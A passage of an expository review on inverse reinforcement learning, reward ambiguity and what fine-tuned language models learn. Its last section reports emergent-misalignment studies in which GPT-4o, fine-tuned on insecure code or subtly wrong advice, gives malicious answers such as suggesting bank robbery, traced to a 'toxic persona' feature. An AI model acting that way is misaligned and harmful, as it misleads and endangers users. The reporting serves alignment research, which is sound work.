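This is an example of reward shaping, which moves reward between an action and the state it leads to. A theorem that Kang credits to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues (2021) describes how much shaping can hide. In an environment with fixed dynamics and a fixed discount factor, two reward functions lead to the same policy if and only if some function Φ of the state connects them like this:

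$$r_2(s,a) = r_1(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

Here *s*′ is the next state, and 𝔼 is the average over the possible next states. Setting Φ to −2.5 at the café and 0 everywhere else turns the coffee lover into the cycling enthusiast. This takes 2.5 away from the coffee and adds 0.8 × 2.5 to the ride.

Shaping leaves the policy unchanged because it changes the value of every action in state *s* by the same amount, Φ(*s*), which doesn't affect which action is best. The change is the same for every action because whatever shaping subtracts for the next state is added back once the agent gets there. The theorem's converse is that no other change to the reward leaves the policy the same. So unlimited records from one environment identify the reward up to shaping and no further.

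*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that we can clone the behavior and use the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward. This reward always fits the behavior. For the cyclist, it is −0.13 for riding, −2.12 for staying home and 0 for drinking coffee, and the gap between riding and staying home is still 2. With these rewards, he wants only to do what he usually does. Any clone that gives every action some probability therefore has a reward function that explains it, so finding such a function is no evidence that the clone has a goal in the ordinary sense.

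### Which ambiguities are harmless

Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out all the changes that do this in a given environment. They are positive scaling, shaping (which includes adding a constant), and moving reward among an action's possible next states without changing the action's expected reward.

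In an unchanged environment, then, a wrongly shaped reward does no harm. We could even use the clone's log-probabilities to compare two policies the man might follow, because they would give the correct difference in value. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* concludes that we need the exact reward only when the dynamics or discount factor change, or when we want to interpret the reward itself. Asking what a person's goals are means interpreting the reward, so that question requires the exact one.

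Economists often want to predict what people will do when conditions change. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied little, so past sales don't show what a large cut would do. As Rawat and Rust recount, Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated people's car preferences under the high tax and then simulated other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on gasoline would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. A model that only copied current buying habits could not have made that prediction. But the theorem implies that preferences inferred from a single tax regime aren't guaranteed to be right, so the prediction also depends on assumptions about what drivers value.

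### Separating goals from mistakes

So far we have assumed that we know how the man turns his wishes into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function *R* together with a planner *p*, which takes any reward function and produces a policy. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and slips. A pair fits a person whose policy is π if

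$$p(R) = \pi$$

Even an observer who knows the person's policy π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, cannot rule out any reward function, because for any *R* there is a planner that ignores *R* and produces π. Shaping is a milder problem, because we could learn more about the cyclist by closing the café. Here, closing the café would reveal nothing new, because the observer already knows what he would do.

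The natural response is Occam's razor, which favors the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying a planner to a reward takes only a short instruction, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three absurd pairs are almost as simple as the policy:

- The man wants nothing, and his planner produces his behavior regardless.
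- He gets a reward of 1 for whatever he actually does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and his planner takes the largest immediate reward.
- He gets a reward of −1 for whatever he actually does and 0 for anything else, and his planner takes the smallest immediate reward.

Every sensible pair of reward and planner also has a reversed twin, in which both the reward and the planner's use of it change sign. The twin produces the same behavior, and its program is longer by little more than two minus signs. One example is the cyclist who prefers to stay home but has a rationality of −1. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether he loves coffee or hates it.

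A sensible pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes all those prices, but not which one reflects what the chocolate is really worth to the buyer. People's judgments about what counts as a mistake differ between cultures and individuals, and the same person's answers may change with the order of the questions.

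An observer who acts for someone based on their behavior alone could do a lot of harm. Whatever the observer does, some reward function that fits the person's behavior makes the resulting loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### How far the argument reaches

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. A pretrained language model's preference for simple explanations may not work like such a language, because the model has learned from human writing, in which "he wants a coffee" is an ordinary explanation and "he hates coffee and always acts against his wishes" is a bizarre one.

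Other measures of complexity don't obviously help. If we also count the time a program takes to run, the pair in which the man wants nothing still counts as simple, because its planner runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would rule out all three absurd pairs, but a hybrid that uses one absurd pair in some situations and another in the rest could still meet that requirement.

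Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible pairs are more complex, but they don't prove it. Part of their evidence is that people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate goals from errors, which is suggestive at best. The argument from the reversed twins doesn't depend on this claim, so it is the stronger part of the case against relying on simplicity.

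People do infer each other's goals, though, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behavior, and they think a small set of these might be enough. Their theorem therefore allows for a machine that infers goals well, as long as it gets such assumptions from somewhere other than observed behavior.

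Another possible way to identify an agent's goals is to look inside it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house that only four tens would beat, but Bob has been betting as though he has them. Alice calls. She may want his money and expect to win, based on the odds she has worked out from the cards. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and expect to lose because his confidence suggests a stronger hand. These opposite goals lead to the same move. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code and see whether she called because her estimated chance of winning was high or because it was low.

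But this works only if the variable labeled as her chance of winning actually represents that chance. The probes Gilg and colleagues fitted to language models depend on a similar condition.

### Wrong models of human error

An observer can make assumptions about how goals produce behavior, but those assumptions may be false. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a separate problem from ambiguity, in which several rewards fit the behavior and the right one is among them. If the observer's model of behavior is wrong, the right reward may not fit the behavior at all.

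Most IRL methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk. Psychologists have found that people are often sensitive to risk, and that their discounting is closer to hyperbolic, meaning that a one-day delay matters much more to them if it starts now than if it starts next month. So a person may sincerely plan to go to bed early and then stay up late every night. Methods that assume a constant rate allow for occasional slips, but if someone makes this mistake every night, they infer that the person prefers to stay up late.

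Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper identifies which errors in the model still let the observer draw the right conclusions. An observer who uses the exponential formula and needs only the best policy will still find it, whatever the pattern of the person's mistakes, as long as the person tries every action sometimes and the best one most often. If the observer needs the ranking of all policies, the formula can be wrong only in the value of β, and only if the true β is positive. A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates no error. None of the standard models can guarantee finding the best policy if the observer has the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics.

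An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can mispredict what the man will choose. Suppose he gets nothing from the ride and his discount factor is actually 0.5. His coffee must then be worth 4, because 0.5 × 4 is 2. An observer who assumes 0.8 will infer that it is worth 2.5. If a friend brings him a choice of coffee or a pastry worth 3, the observer will predict that he takes the pastry, but he will take the coffee.

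The 2022 results require exactly the right policies, so they left open whether a nearly correct model might be good enough. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors" in the inferred reward. This finding concerns possible errors, and typical ones may be smaller. Chan and colleagues (2021), whom Skalse and Abate cite, also found large errors from wrong models in their experiments, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

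### People who are still finding out what they want

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually assumes that the person already knows which actions serve their goals. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still learning this, such as a film fan who tries many genres before settling on thrillers. If the fan tries westerns early on, a recommendation system that treats every choice as a preference will wrongly infer that the fan loves westerns.

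The first assumption is only that the fan is a no-regret learner. Regret is the total enjoyment the fan loses by not picking the best genre from the start, and a no-regret learner's average loss per film shrinks toward zero. An observer can then do well by guessing that the best genre is the one the fan watched last. This guess is wrong at first, but the total loss from guessing this way is at most slightly more than the fan's own regret.

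However, the observer can't reliably recover the rest of the fan's preferences. A fan who ends up watching only thrillers may like comedies almost as much or may hate them, and both kinds of fan can be no-regret learners. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method of inferring the full reward, there is a no-regret learner on which the method's total error grows in proportion to the number of choices.

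The observer can learn more if the fan always chooses by the exponential formula and the fan's estimates of each genre become accurate quickly enough. Such a fan keeps watching some comedies, at a rate that reflects how much the fan likes them. The observer can then recover the rewards by counting how often the fan chooses each genre, provided that β and the sum of the rewards are known. So an inconsistent person can reveal more about their preferences than someone who has settled on one option.

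### What extra information can settle

Closing the café distinguished the man who wants coffee from the man who enjoys the ride. In general, demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can remove the shaping ambiguity. Replacing the café with another that serves the same coffee wouldn't change the dynamics enough.

Demonstrations take time, so it helps to choose environments that reveal more about the reward. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first estimate the reward roughly by having an expert act in each available environment. Their method then repeatedly picks the environment that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. In their experiments, this needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that worked equally well across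 the environments. Their guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert chooses by the exponential formula with a known β. If the expert falls short of this, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Adding environments cannot solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because their observer already knows what the person would do in every environment.

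Economists often resolve the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action, called an anchor, in every state. In John Rust's model of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost the modeler already knows. Magnac and Thesmar proved that an anchor identifies all the other rewards, given the policy, the dynamics and the discount factor. Kang calls this a normalization and not a restriction, because it doesn't limit what behavior the model can describe. But an anchor can still lead to wrong predictions when the environment changes. If we set the rewards of staying home and drinking coffee to 0, we will conclude that the man cycles for the ride and predict that he keeps going when the café is closed. An anchor helps us learn his goals only if its value is true. Outside data, such as records of how patients fared under standard care, can sometimes supply that value.

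We could instead assume that reward depends only on where the man is, not on what he does. That rules out enjoyment of the ride and leaves the coffee as the explanation. A method called adversarial IRL uses this assumption, and Kang shows that the method also needs deterministic dynamics, enough connections between states in the data, and training that reaches an exact optimum. If any of these four conditions fails, the ambiguity returns.

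Knowing how bad people's mistakes are makes it easier to infer their goals. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh et al., 2026) describes a method in which the learner is given a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result. The learner discards every reward function under which a demonstrator would have fallen short by more than their limit. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set that remains. With enough variety among the demonstrators, the remaining rewards can come close to those that make the ideal policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to ideal. But the limits have to be correct, and each one is a judgment about how rational that person is. A reward that is the same for every action also always survives, because nobody can fall short under it, so the method needs a further rule to exclude it.

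### Predicting an agent whose goal we know

Knowing an agent's goal isn't always enough to predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume an AI system chooses whatever it expects to work best by a standard the observer can measure. They also assume it is grounded, meaning its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where we have observed it. They then ask what we can predict about how it will behave in a different environment.

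In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. It has the exact success rate of each for its usual patients. Forty percent of those patients have good blood pressure, and for them A always works and B works half the time. The AI then has to treat a new group of patients, who all have good blood pressure because they take a second drug.

Treatment A may not be the better choice, because patients who naturally have good blood pressure may differ in other ways, such as fitness, from patients who get it from a drug. The records don't show how the other 60 percent would have responded to each treatment if a drug had improved their blood pressure. In the 40 percent we can observe, A's advantage contributes 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the overall difference in success rates. The other 60 percent could add anything from −0.6 to 0.6. So the AI may believe that A is better by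 as much as 0.8 or worse by as much as 0.4, and both beliefs fit everything we have seen it do.

For two treatments and a yes-or-no outcome, with no other information about the patient, Bellot and colleagues' first theorem reduces to a simple test. We can be sure that the AI won't choose B if

$$P_A(\text{success}, z) > P_B(\text{success}, z) + 1 - P_B(z)$$

*z* is the condition that will now hold for everyone, here good blood pressure. *P*<sub>A</sub>(success, *z*) is the share of all patients given A who had that condition and recovered, and *P*<sub>B</sub>(*z*) is the share of those given B who had it. In the example, 0.4 is not greater than 0.2 + 0.6, so we can't rule out B. If 90 percent of the usual patients had good blood pressure and each treatment worked as well for them as before, we could rule out B, because 0.9 is greater than 0.45 + 0.1.

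Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if we can rule out at least one of its options and strongly predictable if we can rule out all but one. When the test fails for every alternative to B, we can construct a set of beliefs that fits the records and makes B the best choice, so no analysis of the same data could rule out B without further assumptions.

Predicting people is harder, because we often know neither their goals nor their beliefs. If the man cycles to the café on a day when it is closed, he may be going because he enjoys the ride, or he may not know the café is closed.

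### Where a fine-tuned model's goal comes from

Most of these theorems assume that the observer has unlimited data, and several assume that the observer knows the person's exact policy. Fine-tuning provides only a few thousand examples, which leave the person's goal at least as uncertain. Any goal the model acquires therefore also depends on what it knew before fine-tuning and on how training changes it.

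Prior knowledge can help a learner find an adequate reward when behavior alone can't identify one. Skalse and Abate consider a learner that searches only among rewards that were likely before it saw the data. Suppose this group has a 95 percent chance of containing the true reward, and any rewards in it that fit the data equally well lead to the same policies. The learner then finds an adequate reward at least 95 percent of the time, even if the data could never rule out the unlikely rewards.

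Pretraining could provide something like the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing from behavior, because the text includes many remarks about what people want, what they regret and which of their choices were foolish. A person's own writing may also include reasons for their actions, which are evidence about their goals if the person is honest and knows why they act.

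This kind of knowledge is more useful for ruling out strange goals than for choosing between ordinary ones. We can infer from it that a doctor is very unlikely to secretly hate her patients' comfort, but not whether she cares more about comfort or cost, because both priorities are common among doctors.

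## What inverse reinforcement learning recovers in practice

Behavior alone can't single out a person's reward function, but a reward inferred with imperfect assumptions might still predict what the person does better than a policy cloned from their behavior. Researchers can test this by fitting both to the same records and comparing their predictions in situations the records don't cover, but few studies of people do all of this.

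### Sharing onions

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used IRL to infer how much people value helping a stranger. They recruited 300 US adults, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play an online cooking game. Each player ran one half of a kitchen and earned points for every onion soup delivered within a minute. The cook in the other half, secretly a computer program, had to walk further for onions. The player could leave an onion on a counter between the two halves, which helped the other cook but slowed the player down.

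In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White players shared 0.14. The researchers cut that round into 2,958 recordings, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when they put it down. They fitted a reward function to each group using hand-chosen features. Both functions assigned a high value to onions in the player's own pot, but the one fitted to Latino players assigned more value to the other cook having an onion.

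The researchers tested these rewards in six new kitchens, where helping took more or fewer steps than before. In all six, the reward learned from Latino players favored sharing more than the one learned from White players did.

They also tried a task unrelated to cooking, in which an agent receives a salary, pays random expenses and decides at each step whether to give one unit of money to a poorer agent. They translated the features by hand, so that "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource". Having money was worth 1 to each agent. The other agent having money was worth 0.27 to the agent trained on Latino players and 0.08 to the one trained on White players. The agent trained on Latino players donated more often.

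The donation result follows almost directly from the reward, because an agent that gets three times as much reward when someone else has money will tend to give more away. The result doesn't show whether Latino people would donate more than White people in this task, a question Oliveira and colleagues leave to future research. As one reason for doubt, they mention that Maasai men play a standard trust game differently when the experimenter frames it as a local gift-giving tradition.

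The study also didn't compare the inferred rewards with a cloned policy. A policy cloned from the cooks has no "donate" action, so it couldn't have done the second task, but the study could have tested it in the new kitchens.

The game's later rounds suggest a limit to what the rewards captured. In round two, players moved to the harder side, and a random half of them got onions from the program. In round three, they returned to the easy side. Players who had received help then shared about twice as many onions per soup as in round one, while the others hardly changed. The kitchen was the same in rounds one and three, so a fixed reward inferred from round one would have predicted no change. To predict the increase, the reward would have to depend on how others had treated the player.

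### Taxi drivers and new destinations

*A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) does include a clone. It used 24,470 taxi trips through part of Shanghai, recorded over six days in 2015, and compared three kinds of learner:

- A clone learned to predict the next stretch of road from the current one and the destination.
- An IRL model inferred a reward and practiced simulated trips on the map.
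- A third model, using generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), also practiced, but only to make its trips look like real ones, without trying to recover the drivers' reward.

In one test, the models had to predict routes to destinations that were missing from their training data. The clone did much worse than the IRL model with 100 or 1,000 training trips, but about as well with 10,000. GAIL did badly with 100 trips and improved with more, but still did worse than the IRL model.

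Inferring a reward therefore helped most when there were few records. Some of the advantage over the clone probably came from practicing on the map. But GAIL practiced too and still did worse, so separating out a reward seems to have helped as well.

The new destinations were a fairly mild test, since the roads were the same and the models received facts such as the shortest distance from each road to the destination. Rawat and Rust think the method succeeded because a given turn always leads to the same road, and because the aim was to match recorded trips rather than predict how drivers would respond to a change.

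The researchers also let the reward vary by driver for the 50 drivers with the most trips. The average number of edits needed to turn a predicted route into the real one, relative to the route's length, fell from 0.245 to 0.223. This small gain suggests that most of what the model had learned was common to taxi drivers.

IRL has done well with other records of human behavior. In *Predicting Goal-directed Human Attention Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) found that it was better than the alternatives they tried at predicting where people look when they search a picture for an object. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 project that inferred travelers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

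In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) reviewed research on travel choices and found little evidence on actual interventions or on transfer from one road network to another. They warn that a reward that reproduces today's routes may not predict how drivers will respond to a toll or a closed road.

In simulations, where researchers can freely change the environment, inferred rewards often do better than policies that copy behavior. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment by Fu and colleagues in which a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs. A policy trained with GAIL failed completely, while a reward inferred from the same kind of demonstrations let the robot learn a new way to crawl. *BC-IRL* (2023) reports that policies trained on inferred rewards generalized to new settings more than twice as well as cloned policies. But simulated demonstrators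 usually do maximize some reward, and researchers can only assume that people do.

### New people or new choices

Economists have tested a closely related question with lotteries. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) gathered data from 44 groups of people who had stated what guaranteed amount of money they considered exactly as good as a lottery with two possible prizes (its certainty equivalent).

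A preference model calculates this amount from how much the person values each prize. In expected utility theory, the simplest such model, a lottery that pays *z*₁ with probability *p* and *z*₂ otherwise has the certainty equivalent

$$CE = v^{-1}\big(p\,v(z_1) + (1-p)\,v(z_2)\big)$$

Here *v* gives the value of an amount of money, and *v*⁻¹ converts a value back into money. Suppose *v* is the square root. An even chance of $100 or nothing then has a value of 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is the value of a sure $25. With the same *v*, an even chance of $400 or nothing is worth a sure $100, even if nobody has offered this person a prize that large.

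Andrews and colleagues compared two preference models, expected utility and the more flexible cumulative prospect theory, with two machine learning methods that predict the answers without modeling preferences. When the training and test data came from the same group, the machine learning methods did slightly better than the preference models for most groups.

The researchers then trained each method on one group and tested it on another, dividing its error on the new group by the lowest error that any of their methods could achieve when fitted to that group. At the 5th percentile, this ratio was 1.02 for both prospect theory and a random forest, one of the machine learning methods, so both sometimes predicted the new group almost as well as the best method fitted to it. At the 95th percentile, the ratio was 2.62 for prospect theory and 6.42 for the random forest.

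The difference nearly disappeared when the researchers looked only at groups that had seen the same lotteries. So the preference models were better at handling new choices, but not new people who faced familiar ones. This makes sense because a preference model can work out a value for any prize, while a random forest averages answers from its training data and can't predict a value higher than the highest of them.

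If this carries over to the doctor, a clone might do as well as an inferred reward when the choice for new patients is between the usual two drugs, and the reward would help mainly with the new drug. But *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) cautions that such comparisons depend on the task. A model that does well on lotteries with two prizes may do worse on lotteries with more than two.

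### Predicting a change before it happens

Field experiments provide some of the strongest evidence for inferred preferences. Rawat and Rust cite two studies (Todd and Wolpin, 2006; Lee et al., 2026) in which researchers fitted a preference model to a control group and then accurately predicted how a treatment group's behavior changed.

Lee and colleagues studied people who read fiction in installments. After each episode, a reader weighs the cost of the next one against how much they expect to enjoy the rest of the story. The researchers' model used the text of the chapters as well as the reading records, and it assumed that quitting has a value of zero. That assumption gives the other values a fixed reference point, so the model's success wasn't due to the records alone.

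An inferred reward can fail in the same way as a clone if it rests on a wrong assumption. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose reward mixes up what drivers want with how city traffic behaves. The car may drive well in the city and badly in the country. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that many methods pick one of the rewards that fit, often one that generalizes poorly. They propose planning with an average of the rewards in a bounded set instead.

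Even knowing someone's goal may not be enough to predict their choices. In a 2025 study of professional tennis players, described by Rawat and Rust, Anderson and colleagues could safely assume that servers want to win the game. The players still didn't choose their serves optimally, which the researchers attribute to mistaken beliefs about which serves work.

### Learning a reward from written examples

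Developers can also infer a reward from written replies and train a language model to maximize it, as several groups did in 2024. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) added a term to the usual fine-tuning loss that accounts for how each token affects the ones after it. Training was more complicated than plain fine-tuning, but the models performed better and their outputs were more varied. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) learned a reward and a policy together from demonstrations, and also reported an improvement over plain fine-tuning.

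Plain fine-tuning can do surprisingly well, though. In *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) fine-tuned models on demonstrations of harmless replies and scored the results with a separate reward model. The fine-tuned model scored higher than the demonstrations. The flight-simulator clones of the 1990s also flew more smoothly than their pilots, so outperforming the demonstrator isn't good evidence that a model has learned the demonstrator's goal.

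More recent work has looked for rewards that are easier to inspect or that need no separate model. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a reward function as computer code and improves it over many rounds until it explains an expert's demonstrations. People can read the code and check it. On simulated movement, navigation and phone tasks, policies trained with these rewards did well compared with imitation learning.

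*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) extracted a reward for every token from a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning. Training the model further on this reward consistently improved its results on tests of following instructions. Those tests measure the general quality of replies, so a model of the doctor could improve on them without getting any closer to her priorities.

### The reward in every fine-tuned model

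Li and colleagues could extract a reward because fine-tuning is mathematically equivalent to a form of IRL. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) derives a similar result for whole replies. It links fine-tuning to direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies in which people preferred one to the other.

Suppose we want a model that earns a high reward *r* without moving too far from the original model. We could look for the policy π that maximizes

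$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\,r(x,y) - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

*x* is a message, *y* is a reply, π₀ is the original model, and τ is a positive number that sets the penalty for moving away from it. The best policy multiplies each of the original probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}$$

*Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

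$$r(x,y) = \tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \tau\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a given message, so dropping it doesn't change how replies compare. What remains is the implicit reward, which is τ times the logarithm of the factor by which fine-tuning multiplied the reply's probability. We can calculate it for any fine-tuned model, as long as the model gives zero probability to replies that the original model gave zero probability. The fine-tuned model is then exactly the policy that maximizes this reward minus the penalty.

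The table shows the formula's results for three things the doctor's model might write, each treated as a single choice. The probabilities are invented, and τ = 1.

| What the model writes | Probability before fine-tuning | Probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recommendation of the cheaper drug | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| "Warmly" as a sign-off | 0.02 | 0.80 | 3.69 |
| Advice to go to the emergency room for chest pain | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

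The implicit reward measures how much fine-tuning changed the model, which is different from how much anything matters to the doctor or to the model. Reading these rewards as the model's goals would imply that it cares more about signing off warmly than about which drug the patient takes, and not at all about heart attacks. The emergency advice gets zero because the original model already gave it.

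The implicit reward, like the log-probability reward that fits any clone, is not evidence of a goal. If we shuffled the drug names in the doctor's replies before fine-tuning, the model would still maximize an implicit reward, even though no one's goal determined which drug appeared in which reply.

The implicit reward doesn't help us predict the model's behavior either. To find the reward for recommending the new, badly tolerated drug, we first need to know how likely the model is to recommend it, which is what we were trying to predict. If we knew instead that the model had a goal like patient comfort, we could predict its recommendation from facts about the drug.

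Nor is this the only reward that describes fine-tuning. *GFT* (2026) shows that the same training is also a special case of reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, one that is zero for almost every output. For a message with recorded reply *y*\*, fine-tuning changes the model in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

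The symbol **1** equals 1 if the model's reply matches the record exactly and 0 otherwise, and ∇ log π is the direction that makes a reply more probable. In this description, the model gets a reward only for repeating the doctor word for word, and the reward is larger when the match was less likely. Both descriptions are correct, and neither includes what happens to the patient.

Li and colleagues improved a model by training it on a reward it already maximizes. The training may have helped because the model maximizes the reward only in combination with the penalty for moving away from the original model. If we keep the rewards in the table and halve the penalty, the probability of recommending the cheaper drug rises from 90 to 99.5 percent. This helps if fine-tuning moved the model in a good direction. But the probability of "Warmly" also rises, from 80 to 99.9 percent, so the extra training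 strengthens habits along with everything else.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which add a small output layer to a language model to produce a score. Even with the same language model, data and loss, the implicit rewards tended to generalize worse, especially out of distribution, because they relied more on superficial cues from particular tokens. An implicit reward for the doctor's advice might therefore drop when someone gives the same advice without her phrase "I'd start with the cheaper one".

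### Reconstructing a reward from a model's outputs

A reconstructed reward is better evidence about a model if it predicts behavior that was not used to construct it. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz and colleagues (2024) tried to recover a reward they already knew. In one experiment, they trained a model to complete sentences with non-toxic adjectives, using a word list to decide what counted as toxic. They then used IRL to find a reward that scored the trained model's non-toxic outputs well above toxic outputs from the model before training. They tested this reward on the examples used to find it and on new ones.

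The researchers can check the recovered reward because they know the true one. But they had already sorted the outputs into toxic and non-toxic, which gave the method much of the answer in advance. Someone studying the doctor's model wouldn't know whether to sort its replies by price, comfort or tone.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used a model's choices in one game about shared resources to estimate its preferences and how imperfectly it acted on them, then predicted its choices in a different game. The researchers compared these predictions with a baseline that assumed the model had the preferences they intended and acted on them perfectly.

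The fitted preferences predicted individual choices more accurately than the baseline in most comparisons. They also always gave a higher probability to what the model actually did, mainly because the baseline gave its own predictions nearly all the probability and so scored very badly when they were wrong. Their predictions of a game's overall results were less reliable, and for one pair of games they were worse than the baseline's every time. Still, preferences inferred from one game carried some information about the next, which an implicit reward calculated one reply at a time can't provide.

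A model may also choose an outcome without working harder to achieve it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes an experiment in which models chose between pairs of outcomes involving religions, animals, countries or policies. The researchers used these choices to calculate a utility for each outcome, then gave the models tasks, such as writing an essay, in which success would bring about an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. If the utilities represented goals, a model should do better work when success leads to an outcome it ranks highly. The paper instead reports a "utility-behavior gap", in which the models' preferences did not become incentives.

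Gilg and colleagues also calculated their utilities from choices. Such utilities may describe how a model chooses between options it is given, but not what it tries to achieve in the rest of its work. The doctor's model could choose the gentler drug whenever it is asked to compare two, and still fail to ask about side effects when it writes to a patient on its own.

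## How fine-tuning on narrow examples changes a model's wider character

The doctor's replies are all about drugs, so the company would probably test its model only on drugs. But fine-tuning on one narrow subject can change a model's answers on unrelated ones, sometimes as if the model had inferred what kind of person wrote the examples. A model that does this learns more than the recorded behavior, and what it adds might include goals.

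### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. Afterwards, the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment".

They also made two control datasets. One contained secure code, and the other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for it for educational purposes. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of a later model, GPT-4.1, on each of the three datasets. Only the copy that had learned to write insecure code without being asked became misaligned.

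Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested it on 44 other questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

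Fine-tuning on any of the sets of wrong answers caused misalignment, while fine-tuning on the correct sets did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Misaligned models still answer many questions normally. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues found that a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time while staying coherent 99 percent of the time. The misalignment is easy to reverse. After Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice brought the share to 0.5 percent.

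To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, each active on certain kinds of text. They searched 2.1 million features for ones that became more active after training on wrong answers, then added or subtracted these features while the model wrote, much as Gilg and colleagues did with their preference direction.

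The "toxic persona" feature has the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Several other influential features are active on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation based on the training loss. In pretraining, a model learns to write in the voices of many kinds of characters, including villains and satirists. Strengthening one of these characters makes the wrong answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, which lowers the loss. The character's other habits then appear in the model's answers to unrelated questions.

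### Two hundred answers about economics

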